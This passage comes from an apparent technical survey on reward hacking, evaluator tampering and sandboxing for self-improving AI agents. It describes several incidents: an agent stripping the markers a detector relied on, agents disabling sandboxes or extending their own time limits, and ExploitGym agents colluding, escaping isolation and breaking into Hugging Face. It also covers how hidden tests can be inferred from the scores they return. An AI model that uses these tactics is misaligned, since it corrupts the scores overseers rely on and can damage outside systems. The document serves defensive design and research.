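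An exploit can raise a score much further than luck, but most edits do not contain one. Suppose that each edit has a 1% chance of hitting on a flaw that lifts the agent above all honest competitors, and that the edits are independent. The chance that at least one of n edits does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Chance per edit | Over 80 edits | Over 150 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 14% |

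These are also illustrations. The two run lengths come from the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments and its hallucination experiment, but nobody has measured the chance per edit. Edits are also not independent, since the same few models write them all. A model that tends to tidy logging code may do so repeatedly, and a flaw will not be exploited, however long the run lasts, if none of the models would write an edit that exploits it.

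If 1% of edits contain the exploit, a programmer who makes a single edit probably won't see it. But a system that makes 80 edits and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with the exploit in more than half of its runs. The share of bad edits is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from choosing the edit by its score.

EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the early 1980s, showed how well a search can find flaws people have overlooked. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program designed fleets for tournaments of Traveller, a game with about 200 pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 people to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people on board, enough to run the ship.

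EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove the weaknesses it had found, and the next year EURISKO won with a different fleet. Lenat attributes the success partly to the program's lack of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Human designers had mostly followed rules that hold in real life.

Lenat calls these discoveries loopholes rather than naval insights, and sees nothing wrong with them because the goal was to win the tournament. The score and the objective were the same, so this was not reward hacking. If somebody had used the game as a proxy for designing real warships, the same search would have produced the same fleet, which would have been useless for that purpose.

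The damage a flaw does depends on how far it can push the score from the truth. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal, as can happen when errors are long-tailed.

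This is partly why tampering is more worrying than noise. In the 60-task example, an agent that truly solves 40% of tasks has practically no chance of scoring 90% by luck, but an edit that writes a false result into the score file can raise its score to 100% in one step. A noisy score can therefore remain a useful guide as long as such edits are impossible. If one edit in a hundred can set the score to any value, the score can fail badly even though it is nearly always accurate.

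### What self-modification adds

Everything so far applies equally to a system that tunes a chess program and ranks the versions by games won. A self-improving coding agent differs because its edits may reach the code that computes its score. Its later versions also inherit the changes that raised the score, and high-scoring versions have more descendants.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine when a reward-maximising agent can gain from interfering with its own reward. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase the reward it observes. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, the information the function receives about the world. Overwriting an accuracy figure with 1.0, as in Wang, Zhang and Shao's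 example, is tampering with the reward function because it falsifies the function's output, whereas Node 114's edit tampered with the inputs.

The running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. One setting determines whether each rock earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip a setting by walking onto it. An agent that maximises observed reward will set both to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

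Everitt and colleagues claim only that such an agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. Their method uses causal diagrams, which can rule out such a goal but cannot prove that one exists. They say Schmidhuber was perhaps the first to encounter the problem, in his work on Gödel machines. They also credit him with a solution, which is that the agent should judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later.

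Suppose the settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and a visit to the user would correct them. An agent that uses Schmidhuber's rule and foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that ignores this effect when it plans. It does not tamper with the settings or avoid the user, and it collects diamonds as intended.

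These solutions change how an agent plans, so they would do nothing about accidental tampering, which the Darwin Gödel Machine rewards as much as deliberate tampering.

EURISKO, a program that could edit its own code, produced an early example of a hack. It rated its rules by a number called Worth, and one of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached 999, close to the maximum. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about the rule. Its score was high because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture.

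Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might place there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. H59 is a closer precedent for node 114 than the fleet designs are, because it raised its rating by falsifying a record that the rating depended on. H59 was a rule in a 1983 program with no language model, and nothing suggests that it intended to deceive anyone.

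A hack is more dangerous than a lucky score because an agent's children can inherit it. If an agent that can solve 40% of tasks scores 55% by luck, its child will probably score about 40% when tested. If the agent got its high score by tampering, the child inherits the tampering and scores high again. An edit that happens to suit the test tasks can also keep raising scores in later generations, because the system tests every agent on the same tasks, but it may be of little use elsewhere.

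High scorers also get more chances to reproduce. Suppose that the archive contains 19 honest agents that score 40% and one hacked agent that scores 90%, and that none of them has children. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, the hacked agent has a 16% chance of becoming the next parent, against about 4% for each of the others. If the system picks it and its child inherits the hack, the chance that one of the two becomes the next parent is 22%. The rule gives less weight to agents that already have children, but this doesn't reduce the new child's weight because it has none.

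A hack still spreads more slowly under this rule than if the system always picked the top scorer. But the rule favours high-scoring agents whether or not they earned their scores.

### Could a better check solve the problem?

An obvious response is to add a check that accepts an edit only if it is a real improvement. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic check could do this reliably. They call such a check a gate, meaning a program that receives the current agent and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and returns either "accept" or "reject". A gate could be a test suite or a model that reviews code.

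A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. An improvement is real if it raises the agent's true score, which may be impossible for any program to compute. In the simplest such case, the true score is 1 if the agent eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

It is easy to build a gate with one of these properties, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can have both. Suppose that one did, and that the current agent outputs 0, so its true score is 0. Now consider this candidate:

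```python
def candidate():
    if gate(current_agent, candidate) == "accept":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

The candidate runs the gate on itself and then makes the verdict wrong. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Since the gate always either accepts or rejects, it cannot be both sound and complete. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own code like this.

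The same difficulty arises for a procedure that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, if there is one. It also arises for a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, because another program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer, making it a perfect gate without coins. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

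The proof assumes that agents have unlimited time. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee returns with limits on how long each agent may run, how many proposals there are and how long each takes to generate. The gate can then run everything and compare the results. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than any candidate is allowed. Real systems use limits like these. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, had a fixed number of iterations and a strict time limit on each execution.

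However, the guarantee now applies only to the bounded score, which measures what agents do within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time and the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Failed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
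| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts all three updates, because the score counts a late solution as a failure. None of the versions refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

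They also checked their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The theorems are correct but have limited bearing on systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Moser and colleagues say their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being better than the current agent is a property of this kind. Their main additions are the explicit candidate, the extension to searching for improvements, and the conditions under which the guarantee returns.

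The result is also about the worst case. It rules out a gate that judges every possible program correctly, but a gate that failed only on programs written to contradict it would be good enough for most purposes. The proof assumes that a candidate's behaviour can depend on the gate's decision. Moser and colleagues argue that this can happen in practice, since an agent might query the gate, learn from earlier verdicts or read a reviewer's comments. The construction fails if the system generates candidates without any such information, but a self-improving system can hardly do without feedback on its edits.

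Moser and colleagues describe their self-referring candidate as the formal counterpart of an agent that hacks its evaluator. Its resemblance to node 114 is weak, because the candidate predicts a verdict and does the opposite, while node 114 got past one detector through a weakness that the researchers could have fixed. The series of updates in the table is more relevant to practice, because it requires only an incomplete score and a system that relies on it. It is still a constructed example, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not that it is common.

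### Why "tends to" and not "always"

Whenever a system picks the best of many noisy scores, the winner's score will be too high on average, because selection favors lucky results. Using more test tasks can make this error small.

Whether selection favours exploits depends on the system. An agent must be able to make an edit that raises the score more than honest edits do, and the agent with that edit must survive long enough to have descendants. Experiments suggest that reward hacking is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. In experiments with coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) reports proxy gains without real gains in 73.8% of attempts to optimise code for graphics chips and in 46.8% of attempts to optimise algorithms.

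There is also direct evidence that selecting on a score does not always reward its flaws. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32% over a self-improvement run, although the system never selected for less reward hacking. Selection on SWE-bench scores also made the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents better at programming. Its best agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

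Real improvements and exploits can both raise an agent's score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent was so basic that real improvements were easy to find. As a run uses these up, exploits are likely to make up a growing share of the edits that still raise the score. Skalse and colleagues cite reinforcement learning experiments with this pattern, in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. A score that is reliable early in a run may therefore become unreliable later, even if nobody changes the evaluator.

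## Keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach

Designers can prevent much tampering, though not other kinds of reward hacking, by keeping the score where the agent cannot change it. They must decide where the scoring code runs, who can write to it and to the records it uses, what the agent can read, and how much feedback it gets each round.

### What separation costs

Running the scoring code inside the same program as the agent is the easiest option and is fast and simple to debug, but an agent that can edit the program can also edit the scoring. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a user's program to raise a score, keeps the scoring separate from the agent. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains that AlphaEvolve proposes programs and receives scores but never runs the evaluator. The user has to host and secure the evaluator, which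 is more work, and needs a sandbox to contain each proposed program while the evaluator runs it.

A score depends on the test data, the logs, the saved results and the rule that picks the winner, as well as the scoring code, so write access to all of them matters. But evaluators have bugs too, and locking everything prevents the agent from fixing them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a group of systems that automatically revised prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. One label in the test data was wrong, and the optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match it. Locking the test data would have preserved the error. In Wahi's design, no component both proposes and applies a change, and fixed automatic checks can override the model that grades the proposals.

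An agent can safely edit its own checks if the official score doesn't use them. The best Polyglot agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* wrote a routine to compare its attempts at a task. The routine counted a passed test wherever the letters "ok" appeared in the output, so it counted "not ok" as both a pass and a failure. The error could lead the agent to submit a worse attempt, but it could not raise the agent's benchmark score, because the benchmark ran its own tests.

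Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that passes them without solving the task. It also makes failures harder to learn from, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step receives the private tests. A common compromise is to give the agent one set of tests to work with and judge it on another. Anthropic did this in testbeds for automated research, reporting results only on held-out data. It also removed exploitable patterns from the data.

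Even hidden tests leak information through the scores they return. Suppose a hidden test has 60 yes-or-no questions and the system reports the exact score after each round. A search that changes one answer at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score, will have all 60 right after 60 rounds without the agent having to solve any of the questions. Reporting only whether a version was accepted would not prevent this, because the search uses only that information. Requiring a gain of several questions before accepting a version would make the search much harder, as would replacing the questions during the run.

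However, a search with too little feedback may make no progress. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that when a score records only wins and losses, many candidates tie, so the search cannot rank a near miss above a poor solution.

### The choice that mattered for the markers

In the marker experiment, the checks were hidden but the agent could edit the log, so the relevant safeguard would have been to restrict write access to it. Moving the checking functions to another machine would have changed nothing, because they would have received the same log without markers. Less detailed feedback probably would not have helped either, since an agent can tidy its logging code without any feedback.

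A fixed layer between the model and its tools could have kept a second record of every tool call. The agent could then have reorganised its own log, as node 96's ancestors usefully did, without changing the copy used for scoring. The scorer would still have needed a way to recognise an invented call in Claude's text, but it could have checked each suspected call against the second record. A simpler precaution would have been to reject any log in which tools had run but no markers appeared, instead of treating it as clean.

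### AIDE²: public scores for the agent, private scores for selection

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, separates the score an agent works with from the score that decides whether to keep it. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine learning model. It proposes changes, sees a public score for each, and finally returns one solution. The system then scores that solution on private data that the inner agent never sees. The agent's grade, g, is its average private score over all T tasks:

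g = (private score 1 + private score 2 + … + private score T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best agent. The new version replaces the old one only if it gets a higher grade. Neither agent can edit this rule, although the second agent can change how the research agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it returns.

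Each task also has a fixed dollar budget for both model usage and running the solutions. Without this limit, a rewrite could raise its grade just by spending more.

Srikanth and colleagues started from a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent. The tasks covered machine learning, contest-style optimisation problems and improvements to other agents' code. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

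The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that played no part in selection. The margin was large on contest problems (1,790 points against 1,511) but negligible on a benchmark of machine learning research (19.9% against 19.6%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point).

The loop was not fully recursive, because the human-built agent made all the rewrites in the main run. In a separate test, an improved agent made them instead, and three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues consider the comparison inconclusive.

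The best evidence for separating the scores is that about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A system that selected on the public score would have preferred them. Some of these disagreements must be noise, since two noisy scores will sometimes rank close candidates differently, so a quarter is not the share of rewrites that exploited the public tests.

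The inner agent never saw the private scores, but the outer agent read the resulting grades and could adapt its next rewrite to them, which is why the outside benchmarks matter.

### The scoring script that the agent repaired

One task's private scoring script had a bug that made every test case fail if any one did. The final agent contained a patch that stopped this. The outer agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

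This is a good outcome, but it also shows that the separation was incomplete. The patch edited the agent, yet it changed the result of a scoring process that was supposed to be independent. If one edit could stop the script from crashing, another might have been able to influence the score in harmful ways. The repair probably also raised the agent's grade, because without it the agent lost all credit on the task after one failure. Srikanth and colleagues do not report how much of the total gain came from the repair.

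The selection rule cannot distinguish a repair like this from node 114's removal of the markers, because both raise the score. A person has to read the changes to see that one made the measurement more accurate and the other disabled it. It would be safer to let the agent report a suspected bug to someone who can fix the evaluator and regrade the earlier versions.

### Less reward hacking, for unknown reasons

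Srikanth and colleagues measured the fall in reward hacking from 55% to 32% on writing fast programs for graphics chips, a type of task that the run had not used. They counted a program as a hack if it crashed in real use or lost most of its speed gain there. An intermediate agent and the human-built agent both had a rate of 39%.

The test covered only 38 pairs of a program and a setting to use it in, so these rates correspond to 21 hacks for the first agent, 12 for the last, and 15 for each of the other two. If the pairs were independent, the fall from 21 to 12 would be about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The difference of three between the last agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance.

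Nobody knows which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction that the outer agent added to every request for code, reminding the model that its score would depend on private data and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. Another is a check that makes the model try again when its code is almost empty. A third safeguard, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, can be ruled out because it never changed the agent's choice on the outside benchmarks. Testing the final agent with one change removed at a time would help settle the question.

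Even when scores are private, luck can affect which rewrites are accepted. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a rewrite with a falsely high score becomes the basis for all later ones. They treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. The seven accepted rewrites gained only about 0.011 each on average, so one or more of them may have been no better than the version it replaced. An inflated score can also block real improvements, because later rewrites have to beat it.

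### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

AlphaEvolve usually improves a program that the user supplies, not its own code, but it faces the same problem of protecting a score from a search. InfoQ (2026), reporting on its general release, notes that it works only where software can measure quality automatically. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks:

| Risk | Recommended response |
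|---|---|
| The search raises one part of a combined score and ignores the rest | Give that part less weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right |
| The search breaks a rule because the gain exceeds the penalty | Increase the penalty, and state that such solutions are invalid whatever they score |
| The search finds inputs that make the evaluator return too high a score | Use fixed random seeds, and check the winners on held-out data |

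It also recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see and checking that nothing outside the editable part of the program has changed. An answer that arrives within microseconds is suspicious because the program has probably stored it in advance.

These are sensible precautions, but Google Cloud publishes no figures on how often they work. Some also have side effects. Fixed random seeds, for example, give the same program the same score every time, but they let the search adapt to those seeds, so the final check on held-out data is essential.

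Google Cloud advises against using a language model's judgement as the live score, calling it slow, noisy and "quick to reward-hack". If experts can compare solutions but cannot write a formula for quality, it suggests asking them to choose repeatedly between two solutions and fitting a simple statistical model to their choices. This gives the search a fixed function to optimise, but the function is still a proxy and may wrongly score solutions unlike those the experts compared.

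The guidance is less consistent about how to score partly correct programs. *Quantify the optimization target* calls for correctness to be a hard gate, so that a wrong program fails however fast it is, and describes this as the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8, so that the search has a signal that the program is close to correct. Under Google Cloud's rule, a fast program that fails a test might outrank a slow one that passes them all.

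Careful weighting can satisfy both aims. *Scoring approaches* gives the example of a game in which each match won counts for one point and the share of possible points scored counts for less than one. Applied to five tests, the rule would be

score = tests passed + w × speed, with w below 1 and speed between 0 and 1

A correct program then scores at least 5, and a program that fails even one test scores less than 5, however fast it is. The scores of programs that pass only some tests still guide the search.

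Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes an evaluator that returns an overall score, the separate parts of that score, and logs that go into later prompts so that the model can learn from its errors. A log that prints the expected answer beside the wrong one would reveal the hidden test, even if the model couldn't see the scoring file. Users who want to keep their tests hidden therefore need to check the logs as well.

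### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues against keeping the evaluator fixed, because some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic benchmark, and agents can outgrow or exploit the benchmarks that do exist. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

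In one of their experiments, an agent wrote papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the set used for selection, although human reviewers had rejected half of the papers in the reference data. A reviewer that accepts everything gives the search no way to choose between writers, even if its code is protected from edits.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators during the run, but it divides the run into epochs and changes the evaluator only between them. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents while the search develops possible replacements and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor is a set of real accept-or-reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a replacement takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current evaluator.

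The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because an 80% from a lenient reviewer isn't comparable to an 80% from a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues turned this off, the search kept returning to the same agents because of their old scores.

To avoid selecting candidates that scored well by luck, the system ranks them by a cautious estimate of accuracy, a value that the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability given the results so far. An evaluator that judged five of five examples correctly gets about 0.61, while one that judged 90 of 100 correctly gets about 0.84. AIDE²'s selection rule compares plain averages, without this correction.

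Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor. If each estimate is within η of the truth, then

new evaluator's accuracy ≥ old evaluator's accuracy − 2η

If estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, for example, one replacement can cause a loss of at most four points. The guarantee applies to the anchor examples, not to new work by the agents.

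Agents in this design still cannot change the anchor, the code that runs the scoring, or the rule for replacing evaluators. The anchor serves the same purpose as the proof requirement in *Gödel Machines*, where the machine may change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful under its current utility function.

*DUET* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that use tools. It keeps the language models fixed and alternates between improving the prompts and skills of the agent that solves tasks and those of the agent that grades the solutions. The grader is updated too because one designed for early versions of the solver may not suit later ones.

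### Better evaluators or drifting ones

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use "evaluator drift" for changes in the criteria by which a system judges its updates. They warn that if an evaluator learns from outputs that it or its predecessors selected, its blind spots may grow. Freezing the criteria is not a complete answer, because a fixed evaluator can also distort selection, as the reviewer that accepted all 75 papers did.

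When the judge evolves alongside the agent, the agent's score no longer has a constant meaning. Suppose a writer's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 50% when a new reviewer takes over, and then climbs back to 80%. The later papers suit the new reviewer better, but they are better papers only if the new reviewer is a good judge. To find out whether the papers improved, someone has to compare the early and late ones using a judge that did not evolve alongside the writer.

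Iacob and colleagues had panels of AI judges score the finished agents, and each panel included the evaluator that had evolved in the same run. The effect of leaving it out differs between papers and proofs:

| Judged by | Red Queen agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted, all four reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| Papers accepted, without the evolved reviewer | 43.7% | 25.7% |
| Average proof score out of 7, all three graders | 4.33 | 4.07 |
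| Average proof score, without the evolved grader | 4.03 | 4.08 |

For papers, the Red Queen agent's large advantage over an agent from a search with fixed evaluators remains without the evolved reviewer. For proofs, its advantage over a system designed by people is small and disappears without the evolved grader. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen agent's proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 40% and 45%. The evolved grader may have recognised good proofs that the others missed, or the agent may have learned the grader's preferences. The evolved grader agreed best with human grades on the test data, which supports the first explanation, but those data did not include the new agent's proofs.

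The result for papers depends entirely on AI judges. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models judging other models can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, for example by all preferring fluent text to accurate text. Agreement among the judges is therefore not enough to show that the papers improved.

Programming offers a firmer check, because tests can show whether a change to the code works. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer together with the agent that wrote the code. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the changes that failed the tests. The last one accepted 21% of them, but only 35% of the changes that passed.

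It was still more accurate than earlier reviewers. On 337 changes that both had assessed, the average of its accuracy on passing work and its accuracy on failing work was 64%, compared with 52% for the earlier reviewers and 50% for guessing. Progress on the anchor therefore carried over partly to new work.

The benefit to the agent that wrote the code is less certain. It solved 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the version from a search without the reviewer, a difference of only two tasks. The best coding agent also appeared before the last reviewer took over, when the reviewers accepted nearly everything and, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, gave the search almost no signal. Any real advantage probably had another source, perhaps edits to code that the reviewer and the coding agent shared.

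Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct the paper reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the Red Queen run, they collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator reviewer.

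No human expert assessed the quality of the AI papers, so it is unclear whether this made the reviewer better. The method treats every paper in the collection as one that should have been rejected. That corrected a real fault in the reviewer if most of the papers were poor, but if some were good, the new reviewer learned to penalise AI-written text regardless of merit.

The anchor limits what this kind of system can achieve. Iacob and colleagues note that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one still limits them to the judgements it already contains. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes its own criteria without an external constraint. The Red Queen Gödel Machine falls between the two, because its evaluators change but its anchor does not. Adding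 newly graded examples from each epoch to the anchor could keep it relevant to the agents' latest work, provided that the grades came from human experts or tests rather than the evaluators.

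## Sandboxing the agent, and what a sandbox does not protect

Keeping the scoring away from the agent protects the score, but not the computer the agent runs on or the other systems that computer can reach. A self-improving agent constantly runs code that a language model has just written, and some of that code will misbehave whether or not it raises the score. Researchers therefore run these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, network, credentials, time and computing resources a program can use.

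### The layers of a sandbox

Most sandboxes combine several restrictions, each against a different kind of harm.

File isolation gives the agent its own copies of the files it needs and hides everything else on the machine. If the agent deletes a folder by mistake, it destroys only its copy.

Network restrictions limit which other computers the agent can contact, making it harder for the agent to leak data, attack other systems or download answers. They can rarely cut it off completely, because the agent code has to reach the language model, which usually runs on another machine. Designers therefore tend to block everything except a short list of connections, and they have to defend every connection on that list.

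Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let a program act on someone's behalf. An agent that holds a key for publishing code can publish code, even if the sandbox isolates its files well. It is safer to keep keys outside the sandbox, in a separate program that makes only permitted requests for the agent. Where that is impractical, keys can at least have narrow permissions and expire soon after they are issued.

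Time and resource caps limit how long a program runs and how much memory, disk space and processor time it uses. Generated code can easily contain an endless loop, so these caps matter even if nobody expects an attack. They work only if something outside the program enforces them.

A fresh environment for each run removes whatever the last run left behind, such as altered files, background processes or notes that a later agent might read.

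The last layer is a stop control outside the sandbox. It lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent without its cooperation. An agent that is overloaded or has broken its own code may never respond to a request to stop.

### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes use containers, virtual machines or both. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system isolates from other processes. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host.

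Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape into the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel normally needs a second flaw to get out. Virtual machines are therefore the stronger boundary, but OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's test attacks on its own systems.

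Containers typically start in about a second and need little memory beyond what the program uses, whereas a conventional virtual machine first has to start a whole operating system. Stripped-down virtual machines have reduced this difference.

For a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, using virtual machines instead of containers would probably add little time or expense. Testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each takes 4,800 attempts. If a virtual machine took 30 seconds longer to start than a container, that would add 40 machine-hours, many of them in parallel, to a run that lasted two weeks. Testing already cost almost $6 per task, so a few cents more for a virtual machine would hardly matter. The delay would matter more when training a model on millions of short tasks, because starting the machine may take as long as the task.

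A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than a container does, but if an operator carelessly puts a powerful access key inside either one, the agent can use it.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine used

Zhang and colleagues describe their safeguards in a safety discussion and an ethics statement, which cover some layers better than others:

| Layer | What the two statements report |
|---|---|
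| Files | Agents ran and edited themselves in isolated sandboxes and could not modify the host |
| Network | Access was "limited", with no further details |
| Credentials | Nothing about the experiments, only a promise to remove keys from the published logs |
| Time and resources | Strict limits on both |
| Fresh environment | Not mentioned |
| Outside stop control | Not mentioned, apart from the time limits |

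The researchers also monitored scores and code changes, could return to any earlier version in the archive, and did not use the resulting agents on real software projects. For future systems, they suggest including a component that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

The two statements differ on what the agents could edit. The safety discussion mentions only the agent's own code, but the ethics statement adds "evaluation harnesses". Read literally, this means agents could rewrite the code that tests them, but nothing else in the paper suggests that. Anyone repeating the experiment should find out whether agents could edit the harnesses before starting.

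These safeguards did not stop node 114 from removing the markers, because the agent was editing a file inside the sandbox that it had permission to edit. It needed no outside connection, no extra credentials and hardly any computing time. A fresh environment would not have helped either, because the archive carries the edited agent code, including any exploit, from one environment to the next. A stop control would have been useless until somebody suspected a problem.

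A sandbox protects the host and outside systems from the agent, but a fully contained run can still end with a false score. Keeping the score valid requires separate protection for the evaluator and everything the evaluator reads.

Some layers help protect the score indirectly. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the original fix. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Network restrictions can prevent an agent from retrieving fixes online, but they would not stop it from editing its own log.

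### Sandbox failures since 2023

Of the best-documented cases in which an AI system disabled, exceeded or escaped its limits, only the earliest involves a self-improving system.

That system was STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023. It starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on itself. The model stays frozen, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers found that the code GPT-4 proposed would turn off the sandbox about 0.4% of the time.

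At that rate, the chance of at least one such edit would be about 27% over 80 independent edits and 45% over 150, though other models and prompts will have different rates. The STOP figure counts edits the model wrote, whether or not they caused harm. An edit that tries to turn off the sandbox will usually be harmless if the edited code controls no setting that the sandbox depends on.

In 2024, Sakana AI reported a similar problem with the AI Scientist, a system that devises machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes extended its own time limit instead of making the experiment faster, which shows why a time limit has to be kept where the program cannot edit it. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until somebody intervened. The AI Scientist was not self-improving in the way STOP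 was, because it edited experiment code and did not produce better versions of itself. Its developers acknowledged that it had little sandboxing, so the case is weak evidence about how well a proper sandbox holds.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

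Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

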